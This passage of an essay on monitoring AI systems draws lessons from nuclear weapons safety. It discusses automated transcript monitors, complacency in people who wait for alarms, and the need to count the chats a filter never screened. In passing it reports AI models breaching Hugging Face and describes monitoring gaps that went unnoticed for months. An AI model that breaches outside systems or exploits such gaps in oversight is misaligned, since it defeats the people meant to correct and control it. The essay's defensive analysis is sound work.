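1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

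Frequent failures give developers far more to learn from than the nuclear forces ever had. They can also make failure seem ordinary, as happened with Challenger's O-rings. This feedback also covers only visible mistakes, so it did not reveal the missing filters for eleven months.

Developers can also automate some of the dull work. An automated monitor applies the same scrutiny to the ten-thousandth transcript as to the first, and it has no career to protect. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. Automation also leaves people waiting for an alarm, which they do badly. Kroll and colleagues cite the driver of an Uber test car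 who was supposed to step in if the automated system failed but did not do so in time to save a cyclist.

An automated check also has to be running. The simplest protection is the arithmetic that Admiral Donald wanted the Air Force to be able to do with its missile parts:

all chats − chats screened − chats deliberately exempted = 0.

A filter cannot count the chats that never pass through it, so the total has to come from a separate source. If someone at Anthropic had compared the filter's count with that total every month, a difference of millions would have been hard to miss.
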